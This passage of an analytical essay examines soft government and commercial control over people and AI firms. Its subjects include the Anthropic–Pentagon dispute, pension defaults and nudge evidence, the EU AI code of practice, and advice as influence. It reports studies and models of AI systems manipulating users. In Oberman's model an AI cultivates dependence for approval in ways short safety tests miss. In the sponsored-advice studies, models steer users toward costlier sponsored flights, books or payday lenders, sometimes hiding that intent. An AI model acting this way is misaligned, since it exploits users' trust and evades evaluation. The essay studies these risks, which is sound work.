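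On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case, because since 2018 the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

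### Declining to buy and penalising a refusal

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the government's refusal to buy from the penalty it imposed on the supplier. A buyer that dislikes a supplier's terms can decline to buy, and the supplier then loses only that buyer's business. The buyer penalises the supplier when it also damages the supplier's business with other people.

When the government cancelled the department's own contract, it was declining to buy, which cost Anthropic up to $200 million. Telling contractors not to use Claude in products for the department is harder to classify. The department is still choosing what it buys, because a weapon with Claude inside it would come with Claude's restrictions. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, made this case on CNBC in November, noting that the firms in his supply chain develop weapons. He said Anthropic's terms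 ruled out weapons development and battlefield management altogether, which goes well beyond the two restrictions Anthropic describes, though he may have meant the company's ordinary terms.

Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" was a penalty. A company that makes parts for fighter jets would have had to stop using Claude for payroll, which doesn't affect whether the jets work. The ban resembled the threat in the Medicaid case, except that here most of the money at stake came from private customers.

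Philosophers' tests for coercion would usually count the wider ban as coercive, but not a refusal to buy. Although Anthropic had no right to a government contract, it had a reasonable claim to trade with willing customers. The government itself had also made the company's alternatives worse, which Zimmerman considered decisive.

Even a government's refusal to buy can be unlawful if its motive is wrong. Judge Lin objected that the government had excluded Anthropic from all federal defence work to punish speech. Some of the same measures might have been legal with a different motive. This makes the rule hard to enforce, since most officials are more careful than Trump and Hegseth about revealing their motives in public.

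Anthropic didn't give in. It says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though no court has assessed that estimate. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that it raised $81.3 billion by listing on the stock market on 19 November. A company that can raise that much money can afford to refuse the Pentagon, but a start-up that sold mainly to defence contractors would probably have signed.

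### Soft nationalization

The dispute is a useful test of a 2024 prediction. Two AI governance researchers, Cheng and Katzke, argued that the US government would gradually take control of the leading AI developers without owning them, which they called "soft nationalization". They were responding to Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted that the government would merge the developers into a single project like the one that built the atomic bomb.

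Cheng and Katzke thought a government takeover was unlikely because the AI industry was too big and too closely tied to the rest of the economy. It had more than $1 trillion in private funding, and Nvidia, which made most of its chips, was worth about $3 trillion. Policymakers also believed that competition had put American firms ahead. Above all, the government could get most of what it wanted by less drastic means. They expected it to apply these one after another as AI became more important to national security, and to keep full ownership as a last resort.

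They listed thirteen sets of levers, each running from mild to severe. The sets fall into four groups:

| What the government controls | A mild lever | A severe lever |
|---|---|---|
| Management | An official stationed at the company | Government approval or choice of executives |
| Operations | Reports on large training runs | A ban on training above a certain size |
| Security | Background checks on key researchers | Making researchers work for the government |
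| Finance | A minority shareholding | Buying the whole company |

Soft nationalization is much broader than soft control because many of its severe levers are hard restrictions. In one scenario, set in 2035, the government buys a biotechnology start-up outright and bans similar private research.

A reader of the essay objected that some of the milder levers, such as ordinary contracts and oversight, aren't nationalization of any kind. Most American industries have plenty of regulation, and nobody calls them softly nationalized. The reader also worried that the term might turn people against monitoring they would otherwise accept. Cheng and Katzke agreed that the term fits individual levers badly.

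The thesis is also hard to disprove because the list covers almost everything a government might do to a company, from placing an order to taking it over. Nearly any intervention therefore seems to confirm the thesis.

Some of the more specific claims have proved reasonably accurate. The government hasn't taken over a leading AI developer, but it has become much more involved in what AI companies do. Its demand for a share of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from China resembles the profit-sharing on the list.

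The Anthropic dispute only partly fits Cheng and Katzke's model. In one of their scenarios, the US has fallen behind China in autonomous weapons, and the government makes AI developers put substantial resources into military work. The department's demand for "all lawful uses" was a step in that direction. But Cheng and Katzke also expected the government to avoid holding back American AI research and to tie the leading developers more closely to its defence work. Instead, it pushed one of them out. National security may not have been the reason. The D.C. Circuit accepted that it was, but Judge Lin found that the government had acted out of resentment at public criticism, a motive that the model doesn't account for because it assumes officials respond only to threats.

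### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after the D.C. Circuit ruled against it, Anthropic signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence along with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). The companies agreed to have internal controls on their AI work, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for that work.

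The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". It easily meets the first of the two conditions for a contract, since companies give up little by signing and could lose a lot by refusing the president in public. The second is harder to meet, because a company that ignores the accord faces no legal penalty and risks only its reputation and the government's goodwill. All six signatures are therefore weak evidence that the accord will change what the companies do, just as all 100 firms signed the testing contract when they had little to lose by cheating.

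The government's goodwill may matter more than it appears to. After February, every AI company knew the administration was prepared to use its buying power against a firm that defied it, so a company might treat a voluntary promise as compulsory. There is no direct evidence that any of the six signed for this reason.

Auditors could still help, because a failure is more embarrassing when outsiders can see it. Their effect depends on who chooses them, what they may inspect and whether they publish their findings.

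Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo (2026) reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*. Clayton can ask the companies whether they have hired their auditors, but the accord gives him no legal way to make them do it.

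## How far can defaults and norms steer people who are free to opt out?

A default, unlike a contract, takes effect when people do nothing, so its strength depends on how many people keep it and for how long.

### Why people stay with a default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons why defaults affect what people choose. Staying with a default takes less effort than leaving it, people may read it as a recommendation, and they may treat it as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss. Each reason leads to a different prediction about how defaults affect people when more is at stake.

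If people keep a default because switching takes effort, they should switch once they have enough to gain. Suppose filling in the form takes time and trouble worth $50. Someone who would gain $20 by switching would keep the default, but someone who would gain $1,000 would fill in the form.

Procrastination complicates this. Suppose delay costs $2 a day, and any cost after today feels half as large to the person. Filling in the form now feels like losing $50. Filling it in tomorrow costs $50 plus $2 for the delay, which feels like $26, so the person puts it off and reasons the same way the next day. After a year, the delay has cost $730. A little effort can therefore keep people in a default even when the stakes are quite high, as long as no single day's delay costs much.

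If people read a default as a recommendation, their trust in whoever set it may matter more than the stakes. High stakes give people a reason to check the recommendation, but those who can't judge the options may rely on it even more. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults worked less well when people distrusted whoever had set them.

The sense of loss needn't weaken as the stakes rise. Suppose losing something feels twice as bad as gaining it feels good. A person would then give up a default feature worth $100 only for something worth more than $200, and one worth $10,000 only for something worth more than $20,000.

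These reasons are hard to tell apart in practice. *Default as advice?*, a Dutch experiment, asked 1,076 people to make hypothetical choices about their pension funds. Preselecting an option raised the share who chose it by 19 to 28 percentage points. When the researchers removed the implied advice, preselection still raised it by 11 to 22 points, so the advice seems to explain some of the effect but probably less than half.

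Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results and had two coders rate the design of each default. Defaults worked better when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo, but the coders' ratings of how easy it was to opt out made no detectable difference. That may be because few of the experiments varied how hard it was to opt out. Governments do vary this, as Chile did when it replaced a tick box with a notarised statement for people who didn't want to be organ donors.

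The pooled results also show no detectable difference between choices with and without real financial consequences. This is weak evidence about high stakes, because the stake could be as little as part of a participant's payment for taking part.

### Automatic pension enrolment

Pensions provide better evidence, because the money is substantial and researchers can follow people for years. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large American company that began enrolling new employees, unless they opted out, in its 401(k), a retirement account that employers run and often pay into. Participation rose by 48 percentage points among new hires, according to a later summary by Choi, Laibson and colleagues. The rise across the whole company was smaller, at 11 points after fifteen months, presumably because most staff had joined before the change.

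Many of the new employees also kept the contribution rate and investment fund that the company had picked, although few earlier employees had chosen that combination. Madrian and Shea thought this came partly from inertia and partly from employees taking the default as investment advice. Some may have saved less than they would have chosen for themselves.

A default can influence people as much as a generous financial incentive. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salaries. Enrolling people by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as adding 50 cents to every dollar they saved. The researchers attributed most of this effect to procrastination and the mental effort of working out how much to save.

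People enrolled in a savings scheme can still change their contributions, leave their jobs or withdraw money. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) asked how much more people saved once these later changes were counted. They studied nine American firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, and compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

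Under the assumptions of earlier research, automatic saving policies raised saving by an estimated 2.6% of income. The estimate fell to 0.6% after including the factors that research had left out. Automatic enrolment alone added 0.6%, automatic increases added 0.2% at firms that already had automatic enrolment, and introducing both together added 0.8%.

Much of the gap closed because employees without automatic enrolment raised their contributions themselves. Many employees also opted out of automatic increases. In a wider group of 21 firms, only 43% accepted the first increase and 29% accepted the third. Many people left their jobs before they were entitled to keep their employer's contributions, and people who changed jobs withdrew on average 42% of the money in their accounts as cash.

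A second default partly caused those withdrawals. American law lets an employer close a departing worker's account and pay out the money if the balance is under $1,000, unless the worker asks to move it to another retirement account. So a worker who began saving through automatic enrollment could have those savings paid out on leaving by not responding.

Nine firms is a small sample, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that in larger datasets more people, around 60%, accept the increases. When they assumed this higher rate, the effect of introducing both policies rose to 1.1% of income, still well below the early estimates.

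*Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane 2025) found a similar pattern in different data, from over 100 American plans and a British survey. Automatic enrolment raised saving substantially after 12 months but only modestly after 36. Choukhmane's model explains people's behaviour with a switching cost of about $250, whereas earlier studies had put it in the thousands. People who save nothing this year can save more later, so waiting costs them less than it would if each year outside the scheme were a lost opportunity, as the earlier studies assumed. A smaller switching cost is therefore enough to explain why they wait.

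The average doesn't show how much the effect varies between people. Choukhmane found that automatic enrolment made savings considerably more equal. According to an earlier summary of his study, it would have a negligible long-term effect on wealth except among the lowest earners. An employer who wants to help people who would otherwise save almost nothing could reasonably call this a success.

In Britain, opt-outs from workplace pensions did not rise significantly when the minimum default contribution went from 2% of income to 5% and then 8%. The increases made staying in more expensive, but opting out also became more expensive, because employees who left gave up their employer's share, which rose from 1% to 3% of income over the same period. It's therefore hard to say how much inertia had to do with employees staying in.

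### The dispute over average effects

Pension defaults helped make nudges popular with governments, and by 2017 more than 200 public bodies had teams that designed them. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) draws on the records of two large American teams, including unpublished trials. It compares 126 of the teams' trials, covering over 23 million people, with 26 trials from academic journals.

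The academic nudges raised the share of people who did what the researchers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the government ones. Most of the government nudges were simple changes to letters and emails, such as clearer wording or a reminder to pay a bill.

Part of the explanation is that small trials can reliably detect only large effects. The typical academic trial had 484 people in each treated group, enough to detect an effect of 6.3 points or more. The typical government trial had about 10,000 per group, enough to detect 0.8 points. If journals mostly receive and publish clear successes, small trials that found large effects by chance will dominate the published record. In the published version of their study, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to this kind of selection and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

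They left default changes out of both groups, so neither average measures the effect of defaults. Government teams could rarely change a default anyway.

| Source of the average | What the trials tested | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Jachimowicz and colleagues | Opt-out instead of opt-in, for yes-or-no choices | 27 points |
| DellaVigna and Linos, academic trials | Nudges other than defaults | 8.7 points |
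| DellaVigna and Linos, government trials | Nudges other than defaults | 1.4 points |

A second dispute began with *The effectiveness of nudging*, in which Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) combined studies of many kinds of nudge, including defaults. They found some publication bias and an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small to medium. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) argued that the bias was much more serious, and that the average effect could be as low as zero after correcting for it.

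That reply found no evidence for an average effect, which is different from finding that nudges don't work, though its title is easy to misread that way. An average near zero could hide some nudges that work well and many that do nothing. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, went further and argued that the average is meaningless because the studies behind it differ so much. Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, written by the critics, agreed that this was an important problem.

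Data Colada's objection seems to me a good reason not to use any single number for "nudging", but it doesn't answer the charge that the published studies are biased. The government trials are the best guide here because the two teams kept a record of every trial they ran. They suggest that a typical letter or reminder has a small effect, though sending one may still be worthwhile because it costs almost nothing.

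The evidence that defaults work is much stronger, and other critics of Mertens and colleagues made an exception for them. But 12 of the 58 results that Jachimowicz and colleagues collected showed no clear effect or a negative one, and defaults tended to have weaker effects on environmental choices than on consumer ones. A default can often change a decision by tens of percentage points on the day people face it, but the pension studies suggest that much less of the change lasts if people can offset it later.

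### Would a default get firms to test?

Many people want to save for retirement but keep putting it off. The firms in the testing example don't want to test at all, so a default is much less effective on them.

Suppose the supplier includes a safety test in its standard package and opting out costs a firm $250, the same as for Choukhmane's savers. Firm 1 would save $1,000 by skipping the test, so it gains $750 by opting out. Every other firm gains more, so all 100 opt out. To keep 80 firms in the package through paperwork alone, the supplier would have to make opting out cost each firm about $80,500, which amounts to the earlier surcharge.

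The default could still influence firms in two other ways. A firm might infer that the supplier has seen many releases go wrong and knows something the firm doesn't. An executive might also hesitate to sign a form declining a safety test, because someone may produce the form after an accident. Both effects would be strongest for firms with cheap tests, so the supplier might get firms 1 to 10 to test this way, but probably not firm 90.

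### Norms and the EU's code of practice

Inertia affects organisations less than it affects a new employee, because organisations have staff whose job is to fill in forms. A default norm pressures them differently, because a firm that departs from the expected conduct has to explain why.

The European Union has built such a norm into its AI Act. Since August 2025, the Act has required companies that offer general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, to document those models, among other duties. Companies with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Act leaves much of the detail open, so independent experts wrote a code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

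Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the Act's duties apply to them either way. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. One that declines has to convince the European Commission, the EU's executive, that its own approach is adequate, and the Commission has said that such companies may get more requests for information.

By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

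In the testing example, the number of firms that test depends on how much it costs to justify not testing. Suppose the supplier expects every firm to test or to justify not testing, and a convincing justification takes $30,500 of staff time. Firms 1 to 30 test, and the other 70 write justifications. If the supplier turns out to accept a form letter that costs $1,500, only firm 1 tests, so the norm's effect depends on how strictly the supplier judges the explanations.

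A charge of $30,500 would get the same 30 firms to test, and it would move money to the supplier instead of using up $2.1 million of staff time on justifications. Asking for reasons has an advantage when a firm has a good one, such as having found a better way to check its system than the standard test. A charge would penalise that firm anyway.

Meta could make that kind of argument because it had published its own framework for managing the risks of advanced AI in February 2025, several months before it turned down the code. Refusing to sign therefore doesn't show that a company is careless. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also had safety frameworks before the code existed, so a signature doesn't show that a company has changed anything.

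This makes it hard to tell what difference the code has made. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026, including fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A few months is too short to judge the effect of these powers. Comparing Meta with the signatories wouldn't settle the question either, because the same law and fines apply to all of them.

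A company that changed its testing after signing would be more convincing evidence, as would one that gave up its own approach because defending it was too much trouble. The Commission can ask its questions privately, so outsiders may not see much of this. The long list of signatories suggests that most large developers thought signing was easier than explaining their own approach. But fines are available as a last resort, and some companies may have signed because of them.

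### When an AI agent's settings become everybody's default

AI agents, which do things like shop or book travel for their users, could weaken many defaults. An agent can fill in an opt-out form in seconds and without delay. If people told their agents to check their pensions and energy tariffs every month, companies could no longer count on customers being too busy to leave.

But the agent has its own settings, which most users will probably never look at. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, warn that developers, platforms and advertisers could shape what agents do through default settings, contract terms and commercial incentives, without hacking them. The article reports the views of 30 experts at a workshop in Valencia and does not measure how large the effect might be.

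Suppose ten million people use the same shopping agent, and two shops are equally good. Left to themselves, the users would split evenly between the shops. The developer sets the agent to order from shop A unless shop B is at least $5 cheaper. If 80% of users keep this setting and the rest still split evenly, shop A gets 90% of the orders.

Now shop A raises its prices by $3 an order, and the agents keep ordering from it. Someone who orders 50 times a year loses $150, less than the $250 that seems to be enough to stop savers from changing their pension contributions. Together, the 8 million people who kept the setting lose $1.2 billion a year. Most of them never see that there was a decision, whereas an ordinary default influences a decision that people can at least notice.

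Jenkins and colleagues doubt that the problem can be remedied by having the agent ask before every action, because cookie banners have already taught people to click through such requests without thinking. They suggest that an agent might learn what its user wants and ask only before doing something unexpected, but they regard the right threshold as an open question. Whoever sets that threshold also decides which choices users see.

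Users can switch to another agent, which limits how far a developer can steer them. This limit may weaken over time, because an agent becomes more useful as it remembers more of its user's habits and preferences. A user who switches may have to teach them all to the new agent.

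## Can advice alone amount to control?

An adviser has to leave the decision to the person who asked, unlike a shopping agent that can spend its user's money. Advice seems to be the mildest form of soft control because people can ignore it without paying a charge or losing access to anything. How much control it gives depends on what the adviser knows that the other person doesn't, and on how often that person checks the advice.

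### The honest prosecutor

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out how far an adviser can steer someone without lying. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge wants to get each case right, and convicts when a defendant is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. Before seeing any evidence, the judge correctly believes that 30% of defendants are guilty.

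With no evidence, the judge acquits everybody. If the prosecutor orders an investigation that always finds the truth, the judge convicts 30%. But the prosecutor can do better with a less precise investigation, one that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three in seven of the innocent ones. The prosecutor has to report the result truthfully, and the judge knows exactly how the investigation works. For 100 typical defendants, the results are:

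| | Evidence incriminates | Evidence clears |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 |

Half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. So the judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty.

More generally, suppose someone thinks a claim has probability p and will act on it only if that probability rises to a threshold t. An honest adviser can get them to act in at most p/t of cases. In the judge's case that is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. A judge who needed to be 90% sure would convict at most a third of defendants. The limit exists because the judge's average belief has to stay at 30%, so evidence that makes some defendants look guiltier must make others look more innocent.

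If acquitting a guilty defendant is as bad as convicting an innocent one, this advice benefits the prosecutor but not the judge. Without it, the judge acquits 30 guilty defendants in every 100, and with it, the judge convicts 30 innocent ones instead.

The example also assumes that the prosecutor commits to one investigation. A prosecutor who ran five tests and showed the judge only the most damning result would still be telling the truth about that test. A judge who knew about the other four tests would discount the result, but one who didn't might convict far more than 60% of defendants. The limit protects only people who know how their adviser selects the evidence.

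In the testing example, honest advice is much weaker than a price. Suppose each firm thinks there is a 1% chance that its untested system will fail and cost it $50,000, and that a test would prevent this. The average loss is $500, so even firm 1 doesn't test. The supplier then offers each firm a free scan, designed the way the prosecutor designed the investigation. Firm 1 will test if the risk is at least 2%, so the scan can persuade it half the time. Firm 10 will test only if the risk is at least 20%, so the scan can persuade it 5% of the time. Firms 51 to 100 never test, because a test would cost them more than the failure. On average, about two of the 100 firms test, compared with 80 under the charge of $80,500.

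### How reliance grows

The judge weighs every result before acting on it, but people who consult the same adviser every day often stop weighing the advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) describes a driver who asks an AI assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking. A year later, the driver follows it turn by turn and couldn't find the way alone.

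Oberman's model tracks reliance, the share of a person's decisions that follow the adviser's recommendation. If reliance is now r, then after the next message it is:

(1 − f)r + g(1 − r)

In the first part, a fraction f of existing reliance fades each round. In the second, the message converts a fraction g of the person's remaining independence into reliance. In the model, g depends on the message, so a flattering or engaging message may have a high g, while a plain answer may have a g of zero.

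Suppose, for illustration, that g is 0.05, f is 0.01 and the person starts with no reliance. Reliance is 5% after one round, 38% after ten and 59% after 20. It then rises more slowly towards g/(g + f), or 83%, the level at which each message adds only as much reliance as fades. If the adviser stopped building reliance after round 20, reliance would take about 69 more rounds to fall by half.

Oberman measures what the person has lost by asking how much they could still secure if the adviser sent the worst possible messages. In the simplest version, the person chooses each day between a hard task they value, worth 1, and an easy one, worth 0. Without advice, they would always choose the hard task. At 59% reliance, if the adviser kept recommending the easy task, they would choose it 59% of the time, so they can secure only 0.41 a day on average.

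An adviser that always recommended the hard task would leave the person no worse off, but they could still count on only 0.41. Oberman draws on the idea of domination to treat this as a loss of power, though his overall index also counts the good that a helpful adviser does. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice 95% of the time has almost no guarantee, which correctly reflects how much they depend on the doctor staying good. But the guarantee can look too pessimistic, because this patient is probably healthier than one who ignores doctors.

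### When building reliance pays

Oberman also gives the adviser a reason to build reliance by assuming that it is an AI system that aims for the user's approval in each round. A plain, helpful answer gets the most approval in the current round. A message that builds reliance gets 0.1 less but raises reliance from zero to 1%. Users who rely on the system second-guess it less and rate it higher, so this increase adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. The system values each round 5% less than the one before, and reliance doesn't fade during a session.

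In a 15-round session, a reliance-building message in the first round benefits the system over the next 14. After discounting, those gains total 0.097, slightly less than the 0.1 the system loses by sending the message. A 16th round raises the gains to 0.102, so the system does best by building some reliance in 16-round sessions but none in 15-round ones.

In a relationship of 16 rounds, the harm is tiny because only the first message is worth sending, and reliance ends at 1%. In a relationship with no end, the same system would keep building reliance for 64 rounds, until it reached about 47%. A more patient system, which valued each round only 1% less than the last, would build reliance to about 90%.

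The 15-round figure comes from invented numbers, so it isn't a reliable safe limit. The more useful result is that the same system with the same goal can behave well in short sessions but build dependence when it has a long memory. Safety tests that use short conversations could easily miss this.

### Which protections help

Some common safeguards give little protection in Oberman's model. A developer might check before release that no single message can change a user's behaviour much. Every message passes this check when reliance is low, but the messages themselves raise reliance, so later ones have more effect. User approval is not a safeguard either, because it rises as people become more reliant.

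An outside cap on reliance helps by limiting how much of their guarantee people can lose. For example, an employer could cap reliance at 80% by requiring staff to make one decision in five without the adviser. But below the cap, the adviser has the same incentive as before. Even a low cap can permit serious losses, because one bad decision may affect many later ones. Oberman calculates that steering 5% of decisions could take away up to half of what a person stands to gain over about ten rounds.

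The other useful protection is a regular reset that wipes the adviser's memory and returns reliance to its starting level. If the sessions between resets are short enough, the adviser never gains by building reliance. Assuming that reliance resets too seems optimistic, since users keep their habits when an assistant's memory is deleted. Oberman allows for users who begin each session already trusting the adviser, and finds that resets protect them less.

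Neither protection undoes decisions people have already made. Someone who sold their house on an adviser's recommendation doesn't get it back by becoming more independent. Caps and resets limit good advice as well as bad.

The model leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- People often use advice to make a plan of their own. A driver told to turn left may guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route.
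- An adviser can change what people want, as well as what they do about it.
- Skills fade with disuse, so people may become worse at deciding alone even if the adviser does nothing to encourage dependence.
- Reliance in the model doesn't depend on whether the advice is good, and there is no second adviser to consult.

The first and last of these probably make the model too pessimistic about people who pay attention, while the other two make it too optimistic. The model shows that control through advice can grow, but not how common this is.

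### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how strongly AI can persuade people, from four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to an AI system or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics. Nobody knew whether their partner was human.

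The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI systems did better even though the debaters chose the topics, got about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
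| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

During the coaching, debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This narrowed the gap, but the improvement in the debaters' own results could have been due to chance.

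The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were nearly as likely to feel lied to by an accurate partner as by an inaccurate one. The prosecutor in the earlier example has to tell the truth, but these results suggest that a persuasive AI might lose little by getting facts wrong.

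In the last experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 of the participants in the policy experiments in September 2026, five to ten months after the participants' conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

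One conversation therefore gives an adviser little lasting control. Oberman's model is about hundreds of conversations, and nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations with a persuasive AI add up or only replace what fades. The participants had also agreed to take part in paid conversations, whereas a campaign would have to find people willing to spend 14 minutes talking to its AI.

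### Sponsored advice

An adviser can exert control by influencing small choices that people have asked for help with, especially if someone else pays for the recommendation. The adviser may not need to change anybody's political opinions.

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models would favour a sponsor over the user. The researchers, from Princeton and the University of Washington, set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants, with instructions that encouraged but did not require them to favour certain airlines. The models then chose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much, with 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of customer.

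Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. That difference partly protects poorer customers, but also shows that models can adjust a sales pitch to what they infer about a customer.

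The study measured what the models recommended but not what customers bought. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured people's choices. Its 2,012 participants, all regular eBook readers, each chose a book to receive after the study. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

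| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

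Putting a book first, a kind of default, had little effect here. Active persuasion nearly tripled the sponsored share compared with search. Labels and a warning made no statistically significant difference, which is discouraging because disclosure is a standard remedy for advertising. The chatbot had less influence when it hid its intent, but still much more than placement alone.

These results probably overstate how much an adviser could sway a decision people care about. The book was free, and many participants may have been happy with any of several titles. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered $1 instead, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points in the persuasion groups, so most people evidently didn't feel cheated enough to change their minds.

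Asking first for a neutral comparison table is an easy defence for people who suspect a bias. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated parts of the flight experiment on ten open-weight models and two from OpenAI. Asking for the table cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open-weight models, and from 53% to zero in OpenAI's. A table makes it hard to overlook that one flight costs twice as much.

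The defence works only for users who think of it, and only when a comparison reveals the problem. In another test, the researchers told the models to promote payday lenders, and a user then said they were short of money. Both OpenAI models mentioned the lenders or their loans in all 100 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 96%. Someone short of money needs to hear the suggestion not to borrow at all, and a table comparing lenders wouldn't include it.

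Models also change. Maier and colleagues found that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time, compared with about 71% implied by the original study. They suspect that OpenAI updated the model between the studies. Most of the models in both studies are now old, so the exact rates matter less than the finding that a mild instruction from the operator could change what so many of them recommended.

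### A prediction that changes the choice

An AI system can influence people without recommending anything. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this with a version of Newcomb's paradox. Participants could take two boxes, A and B, or only Box B. Box A held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. An AI had supposedly predicted their choice and put $3 in Box B only if it expected them to leave Box A.

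In four studies with 1,305 people, participants could take both boxes or only Box B. The contents of Box B were already fixed when they chose, so taking both always paid $1 more, but many took only Box B. In the largest study, 42% to 45% did so when they wrongly thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 15% when a random device had filled the box.

Leaving the dollar may be reasonable. Some philosophers argue that people should treat their own choice as evidence of what the predictor predicted. On this view, if the predictor is right with probability q, the expected value is 3q dollars for taking only Box B and 1 + 3(1 − q) dollars for taking both, so taking only Box B is better when q is above two-thirds. But participants put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, and those who left the dollar didn't rate it clearly higher than those who took the dollar did. This argument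 therefore doesn't seem to explain why many of them left it.

The effect also persisted when taking only Box B earned people nothing. In another study, people played five rounds against an AI that always predicted they would take both boxes, and 31% still took only Box B in the last round. Naito and Shirado found a somewhat larger effect for human experts than for AI in hypothetical scenarios, such as a job interview, so the influence comes from perceived authority in general. A powerful adviser that announces what people will do may therefore get some of them to act as though they had fewer options than they do.

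### Advice from someone who can punish

These advisers couldn't do anything to people who ignored them, but government officials often can. American courts have had to decide when official advice about speech becomes censorship.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it thought unsuitable for young people. The commission couldn't ban a book or fine anyone. In its notices, it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation, but also reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions and had sent the lists to the police. A police officer would then visit to ask what the distributor had done in response. One distributor, who received at least 35 notices, stopped selling the listed books.

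Rhode Island argued that the commission was only giving advice. The Court accepted that the distributor would have broken no law by ignoring it, but held that his compliance wasn't voluntary and that the notices contained "thinly veiled threats". It still allowed officials to consult distributors privately when the officials are genuinely trying to help them obey the law.

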